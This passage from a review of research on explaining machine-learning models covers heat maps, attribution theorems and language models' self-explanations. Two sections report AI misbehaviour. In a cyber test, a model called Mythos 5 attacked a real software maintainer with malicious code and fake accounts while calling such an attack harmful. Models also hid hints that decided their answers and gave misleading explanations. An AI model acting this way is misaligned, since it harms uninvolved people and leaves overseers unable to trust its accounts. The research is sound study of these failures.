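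| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, and their performance fell when it stopped working. A useful explanation would distinguish them from the networks in the middle row. Those networks' training images contained just as many watermarks, but the watermarks did not help identify dogs.

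Clark and colleagues made heat maps with five common methods, including the one from the horse study. They divided the importance of the watermarked area by the average importance across the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been useful or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

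The researchers then repeated the experiment with the colours stored in reverse, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well, but three of the five methods now tended to give the watermark less importance instead of more. These methods were apparently responding to large numbers in the image file.

The networks trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs, and a map that highlighted the watermark wasn't always wrong. But an operator needs to know whether the model treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, and the maps hardly helped to show that. The study covers one type of network and each method's default settings, and other combinations may do better.

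The horse finding survives this test because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the heat map to choose where to edit the pictures, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine other apparent successes, especially where the important object also stands out visually, such as a bright lesion in a brain scan.

### Planted cues that nobody suspects

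An engineer who receives a model from someone else may not know what shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. In one set, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag.

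The researchers confirmed that the models relied on the cue by adding it to other pictures. They counted a model as relying on the cue if this switched its answer to the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time. The normal models used for comparison switched less than 10% of the time.

The heat maps revealed the tag and the stripes to someone who knew what to look for. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A person who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly suspect a normal model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

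If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag and examines X-rays without one, the heat maps have no tag to highlight. The two kinds of model produced different maps for these X-rays, often considerably different, but nothing in the maps pointed to a missing tag. The engineer would also have only one model, with no normal model to compare it to.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They rated it from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, these were the median ratings:

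| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, which is some benefit. But the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and people rejected the faulty classifier only when they both knew about possible cues and saw scores for named concepts. Those scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", so it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Clinicians who see a heat map beside an X-ray are in a similar position to the people in this study, though the clinicians know more about the subject.

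*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect cues nobody suspected. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that don't. This is a fair way to measure whether an explanation contains information about that reliance, but an operator with a single model has no second model to compare it with.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find two cues they hadn't suspected, but both were visible in the pictures they examined, and they noticed the padding pattern only with the help of software. To check for a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend examining pictures that contain it and generating the explanation for the class associated with it.

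In all these experiments, nobody tried to hide the cue from the explanation method. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates by race or sex while its LIME and SHAP explanations mostly point to harmless inputs. A buyer with reason to distrust a supplier should therefore not treat such explanations as proof that a model is fair.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

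Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee conclusions about how a model's output would change if an input changed, though people often read attributions this way. For example, a large positive score for income in a lender's software doesn't guarantee that earning more would help the applicant.

For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income, and it scores a typical applicant who earns 30,000 at 50 and another applicant who earns 40,000 at 60. If SHAP uses the typical applicant as its starting point, completeness requires it to attribute the whole 10-point difference to income. In one such model, the score might rise steadily with income. In another, it might peak at 65 at an income of 35,000 and still be falling when it reaches 60 at 40,000. A raise would increase the second applicant's score under the first model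 and lower it under the other, but the attribution is +10 in both cases.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. Under the theorem's conditions, any rule for interpreting the scores has a worst-case sensitivity and specificity that add up to no more than 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

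There are two conditions. The model class must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as most neural networks can. The method must also compare the case with others some distance away, as SHAP normally does.

A purely linear model class doesn't meet the first condition. In the example with 0.5a + 0.3b, a's attribution is 0.5 and its distance from the average is 1, so dividing the attribution by the distance gives a's true weight. Plain gradients are also exempt because they don't satisfy completeness. They reliably show the effect of a very small change in an input, but may mislead about larger changes.

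The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show whether increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

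The researchers suggest the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. This works for any question about how the model responds, but it can take many runs. They calculate that if a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

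Rankings of inputs have a separate problem when inputs carry the same information. If a hospital records each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, a model that uses only the kilograms can make the same predictions as one that uses only the pounds. A faithful ranking would put kilograms first for one model and pounds first for the other. If retraining can produce either model, a ranking that was right before retraining may be wrong afterward.

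In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved a general version of this in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked the proof in Lean. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in a definite order all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In lending, income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related, so the main reason given to a rejected applicant could depend on the random seed.

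Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each input's score across 25 or more trained models and reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. This gives a stable account of which inputs matter across many similar models, but describes the one model that made the decision less exactly.

### Explanations after the data change

A supplier may validate an explanation method when it installs a model and never check it again. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, examined how explanations change as the data change. He trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of the financial transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each. The distributions of between 54% and 70% of the inputs changed noticeably in the later periods, but he found no sign that the relationship between the inputs and fraud had changed.

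The detector was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits of the data can separate from the others. An explanation method designed for this type of model ranked the inputs behind each decision. Ozechi tested faithfulness, which he calls fidelity, by replacing the five highest-ranked inputs with typical values and measuring how much the detector's score changed. The rankings were informative, since replacing only the top input changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing one chosen at random.

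Faithfulness then declined slightly, by 9.1% between the first and last periods for the original detector and by 3.5% to 10.7% across all five detectors, four of which he had trained on later data. He also tested whether old explanations still worked for an updated model. The inputs identified by the old explanations moved the new model's score 72% to 77% as much as those identified by its own explanations, and this gap didn't widen over time. An operator who kept using old explanations after an update would therefore have a partly correct picture of the new model.

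The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20, while the explanations remained about nine-tenths as faithful as before. Part of the fall in F1 may be due to fraud becoming rarer, since it made up 4.32% of transactions in the first period and 3.75% in the last. An operator who took faithful explanations as a sign that the detector was working would have missed most of the decline. These figures come from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, so the sizes of the changes may not apply elsewhere.

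Attributions can also help people investigate a change in the data. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) used the averaging method behind SHAP to explain why a model's average prediction had changed. In one example, a model's average predicted chance that a tumour was malignant fell by 25 percentage points between an early group of patients and later ones. Nearly all of the fall came from a rise in the share of cases with low values for one feature of the cell nucleus.

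A hospital could then investigate whether its patients had changed or its laboratory had started to record the feature differently. But the method explains only the predictions, so it can't show whether the lower rate is right. Bewley and colleagues mention related methods that estimate how much of a fall in performance comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. Measuring the second kind of change requires data on the outcomes.

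### Attributions as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that many of these tests set the wrong standard, because attributions are for generating hypotheses about a model, not for certifying its performance. In the case of the photographer's tag, for example, a heat map suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, people recognized that it shouldn't, and an experiment confirmed that it did.

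This defence is reasonable, and it makes false alarms less serious. If a map wrongly highlights a tag, a developer can spend an afternoon cutting the tag out of some pictures and see that the model's answers don't change. Missed cues are more serious, because a person who sees nothing suspicious in the heat maps has no hypothesis to test. The experiments with blurred backgrounds and unsuspected tags suggest that explanations will often miss cues, so explanations that show nothing suspicious are weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

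Clark and colleagues doubt that attributions are useful even for screening. Besides highlighting whatever stands out, attributions can give a high score to an input that doesn't predict the outcome by itself. Suppose a skin sensor reads too high in a warm room, and a model corrects for this by subtracting part of the room's temperature. Room temperature alone doesn't show who has a fever, but the model would make more mistakes without it. A nurse who sees "room temperature" among the main reasons for a fever alert might wrongly think the model is broken.

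So the person judging a highlighted input needs to know how it relates to the other inputs as well as whether it looks relevant. Developers can check that judgment with a follow-up test. For the fever model, they could train a version without room temperature and compare the two versions on patients whose temperature a nurse has taken with a reliable thermometer. For an X-ray model, they could take X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and count the model's errors with the hospital tags visible and with them covered. They would use the attribution to choose which test to run, and the confirmed diagnoses to measure how much the tags affected the model's accuracy.

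## Whether language models' explanations of themselves predict what they do

A language model can explain its answers in words. If a chatbot says that a patient is likely to return to hospital, a user can ask why, and it may reply that the patient had two admissions in the past year. The model generates this reason in the same way as any other text, so the reason may sound sensible without matching what determined the answer. Researchers have no record of the true reasons to compare it with, but they can test whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

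*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user would expect the model to say that starfish swim. If it says no, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

Researchers call the changed question a counterfactual. An earlier study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it helped people guess the model's answers to counterfactuals. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more useful for prediction.

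### Measuring what an explanation adds

An observer can often guess the second answer without any explanation, because many small changes to a question leave the answer the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore collect two predictions. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one. The observer then predicts again with the model's explanation in view. The researchers divide the improvement by the most it could have been, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

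NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The observer's prediction is accurate if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same NSG, because only 0.10 was left to gain. If the explanations make predictions worse, the NSG is negative.

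Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from data tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. Using existing rows avoided impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The remaining pairs were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as the observers.

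Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with an NSG of between 11% and 37%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Prediction accuracy without explanation | Prediction accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. More capable observers gained less from the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79% to 84%, while the weaker Qwen 3 32B improved from 65% to 77%. The explanations helped partly by making observers less likely to predict a change of answer that didn't happen. When a model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a switch 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12%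 to 20% of the time with it.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help predict its behavior more than other sensible explanations of the same answer. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. The advantage is small, since the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the gain.

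One case shows where the advantage of a model's own explanation comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had joined less than three years earlier, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In a changed version of the question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

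### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2. These percentages may include some questions that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that staying on course "is generally preferred over swerving". Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle of not taking active measures to cause harm. When the genders were swapped, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models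 chose to swerve.

Neither model had mentioned gender. Anyone who believed the explanations would have expected both models to stay on course again, since swerving was as active a choice as before. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have affected the answers, but the explanations gave no sign of that either.

Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes questions. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning that reading the explanations made predictions worse. An average over many subjects can hide a result like this in one of them.

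Concealed use of gender or race does not seem to be the main reason models' explanations mislead. On the income questions, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, whereas changing education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures they found reflect the difficulty of describing how the relevant factors combine.

### When people make the predictions

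Language models made all the predictions in that study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The questions need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of only about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study is too small to measure slight effects well. Yet people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

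The same study found far larger gains when language models made the predictions. Averaged across question types, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the gain is inflated because the model judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. In one typical comparison, most of the improvement came from the weaker judge guessing more often. It guessed on 57% of questions without explanations and on 91% with them, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. On the questions it guessed on, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

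The gain also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Some changes replaced a word with a related one or altered a quantity, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Others added background facts or reversed an assumption, and a language model wrote the new questions in three further sets. People's predictions improved most on questions with added facts, from 76% to 82%, and hardly improved on those written by language models. Each figure comes from only 100 predictions, so the ranking is uncertain. The weaker judge usually gained most from replaced words, while altered quantities gave the stronger judge some of its largest gains. Added facts helped the stronger judge less, because it already predicted many of those answers without an explanation.

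People's notes on their predictions suggest why explanations sometimes fail to help. The explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but helped little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

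These results make it risky to treat a model's gain as an estimate of a person's. Hong and Roth's model judge agreed with people only about 60% of the time on the questions that both answered. Mayne and colleagues used newer models and a different kind of question, so their observers may resemble people more closely, but they didn't test this.

### Hints that models leave out

Other research is much less encouraging. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint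 only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted the cases where the model switched to that wrong answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall it did so in 70% of cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

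| Hint | Share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 70% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79% |

Models least often acknowledged the two most ordinary hints. A doctor, for example, may well tell a chatbot what a colleague thinks or remind it of an earlier answer.

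Young's acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate also depends heavily on how responses are judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main method gave 68%, while a method that searched for keywords first gave 99%. It is safer to conclude that models often fail to mention hints that decided their answers than to rely on any particular percentage.

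An operator who sees only the final answer learns even less. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Why both findings can hold

Suppose a model predicts readmissions mainly from past admissions and the number of medicines, and its explanations name both. An observer who reads them will predict its answers well when these inputs change. Suppose the model also predicts no readmission whenever a doctor adds "I think this patient will be fine", but its explanations never mention the remark. A simulation test using patients' records would give the explanations a high score because the records don't contain the remark, while a hint test would give them a low score because it changes only the remark.

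Explanations can improve an observer's predictions overall even if the observer mispredicts every answer that a hint decided. For example, an observer might predict 700 of 1,000 answers correctly without explanations and 790 with them, which gives an NSG of 0.30. If a hint decided 50 of the answers, the observer could have got all 50 wrong even with the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues describe a hint test as a simulation test in which only the presence of the hint changes. They argue that such tests are becoming less informative because the newest models increasingly resist hints. Young's results suggest that hints still swayed many open models, which on average switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of hinted runs. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would remain useful if a model had a reason to misreport its reasoning.

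For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations written for the user helped observers more than the full chain of thought, despite being about a fifth as long. Young found that the chain of thought was much more likely to mention a hint. An operator may therefore learn more about how a model weighs a patient's details from the short explanation, but be more likely to find signs of outside influence in the chain of thought.

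### Answers about an attack, and the attack itself

An operator could also ask a model whether an action would be harmful before letting it continue. A July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how this can fail. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test gave it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack caused no real-world harm.

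Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let Mythos 5 continue its task or asked it about the situation.

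With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, and with more additions it gave this answer more often. But when it continued the task instead, its rate of attack didn't fall, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. Someone who asked the question and trusted the answer would have expected it to stop. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

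Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. The models sometimes suspected that their surroundings were simulated, which complicates the comparison, though the researchers don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

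These answers were judgments about a possible action, not explanations of a past one, so they don't contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. But they do show that a model may behave differently when it answers a question than when it is in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they didn't know enough about its training to test this.

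A model's reasoning during the task can still be informative. In a wider set of simulated tests, some models that stopped short of an attack reasoned mainly that it was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and two others mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that these models might attack more often where attacking is easier. Researchers could check this prediction with a new test that has fewer obstacles.

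### Predictable answers and correct answers

In the simulation tests, a prediction succeeds if it matches the model's answer, and nobody needs to know the truth. Mayne and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the recorded outcomes in the six tables of data, leaving out the moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers. Two of the models make a revealing pair:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
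|---|---|---|
| Observers' accuracy in predicting its answers, with explanations | 82% | 81% |
| NSG | 35% | 35% |
| Model's own accuracy, averaged over the six tables | 67% | 50% |

The two models were almost equally predictable, and their explanations helped observers equally, but Gemma was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers.

Predicting a model's answer can help someone catch an error if they also know about the subject, as doctors know about asthma and pneumonia. Likewise, the method that used a model's internal features to predict whether its answers were correct needed examples that people had already marked right or wrong.

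When models said they were more confident, their explanations helped observers more, but their answers were not more often right. Mayne and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by about 12 percentage points when confidence was high, 10 when it was medium and 5 when it was low. The models' answers were right 57%, 58% and 68% of the time, respectively. Low ratings were rare, so the last figure may reflect which models used them and on which questions. Still, an operator who relied more on the high-confidence answers would have been wrong at least as often.

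## Experiments with people who work with a model

An operator who can predict a model's answers still has to decide which ones to accept. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. A useful explanation would reduce both. To test whether an explanation does so, researchers give several groups the same model, vary what each group sees of it, and compare their decisions.

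### A price model with visible coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

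A second version of the model added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one apartment in the experiments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups used the two-input model and two used the eight-input model. In each pair, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. They practised on ten apartments with the real sale prices shown, then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, the groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

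People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, so a short visible formula does make a model easier to simulate. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, although participants would have made smaller errors on average by copying the model's predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists average errors from this research of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people using the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

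The last two apartments were different, because there the model was badly wrong. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, and it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict a price of $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. It therefore adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, which someone living in a one-bedroom apartment would hardly need.

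People with a model overpriced these two apartments compared with people without one. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. For the two-bathroom apartment, the researchers found no significant difference.

The screen showed the source of the error, a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom, the whole time. That figure isn't absurd for most apartments, probably because those with more bathrooms also tend to be larger and more luxurious, but it is absurd for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. To catch the error, a participant had to notice that combination among eight facts and connect it with the coefficient. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers drew people's attention away from the apartment itself.

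Another cause they considered is that people who knew the coefficients had just calculated the model's high price themselves, which may have raised their own estimates. People with a black box often guessed that the model would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout.

### Estimating first, and a warning

The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were almost the same.

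In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates with its help. This allowed the researchers to measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either. This time, though, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's large errors about as well as everyone else. They may have looked at each apartment more carefully because they first had to price it unaided.

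The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the attention theory directly. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which removed one possible source of the upward pull. They also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a message in red warning them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. Both groups corrected the model more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

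A person or a program has to recognize unusual cases before a warning like this can be given. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognize them. They also suggest asking operators for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

The coefficients did help the researchers find the fault. They saw the large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the test apartments to exploit it, which would have been harder with a black box. They had time, and they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail. This supports Rudin's claim that readable models help developers find errors, but the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another, did not get this benefit from the same formula.

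### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might provide a fairer test of explanations than online volunteers, who are not experts in property. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors, but nobody had established whether they work.

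The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image explanations as well, of the general kind that Adebayo and Clark tested. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

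| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. However, the interval is wide enough to include both a slight worsening and a recovery of more than half the loss, so the study is stronger evidence against a complete remedy than against a partial one.

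Smaller medical studies also find that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured trust, satisfaction or understanding, which can rise without diagnosis improving.

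*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared explanations with plain performance figures, which is closer to the choice an operator faces. Its 121 participants received AI advice along with the system's performance figures, the contribution of each input, or similar examples. Average sensitivity was nearly the same in all three groups, between 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.10 when participants used a conventional clinical rule.

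### Military targeting

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real decision-support system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Legal scholars often assume instead that soldiers will approve whatever targets an AI system recommends. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the participants' distrust and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

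Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

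The experiments measured reliance and deliberation. They are good evidence that explanations can change both, and that overreliance isn't inevitable. But whether the change in reliance was an improvement depends on how often the system's recommendations are right. Reducing distrust of a targeting system will prevent some mistakes if the system is usually right, but the participants' original reluctance was safer if it is often wrong. More careful deliberation may help in both cases, but only if it affects the decisions.

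### Confidence scores against explanations

Earlier experiments often found that people decide better when they are given explanations of a model's output. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the model was far more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

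One group worked without the model. A second saw the model's recommendation and a confidence score, and the others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported an answer. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw recommendations and confidence scores were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the evidence for the model's answer were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations gave no significant improvement on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

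On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, so people saw a plausible argument even when the model's recommendation was wrong.

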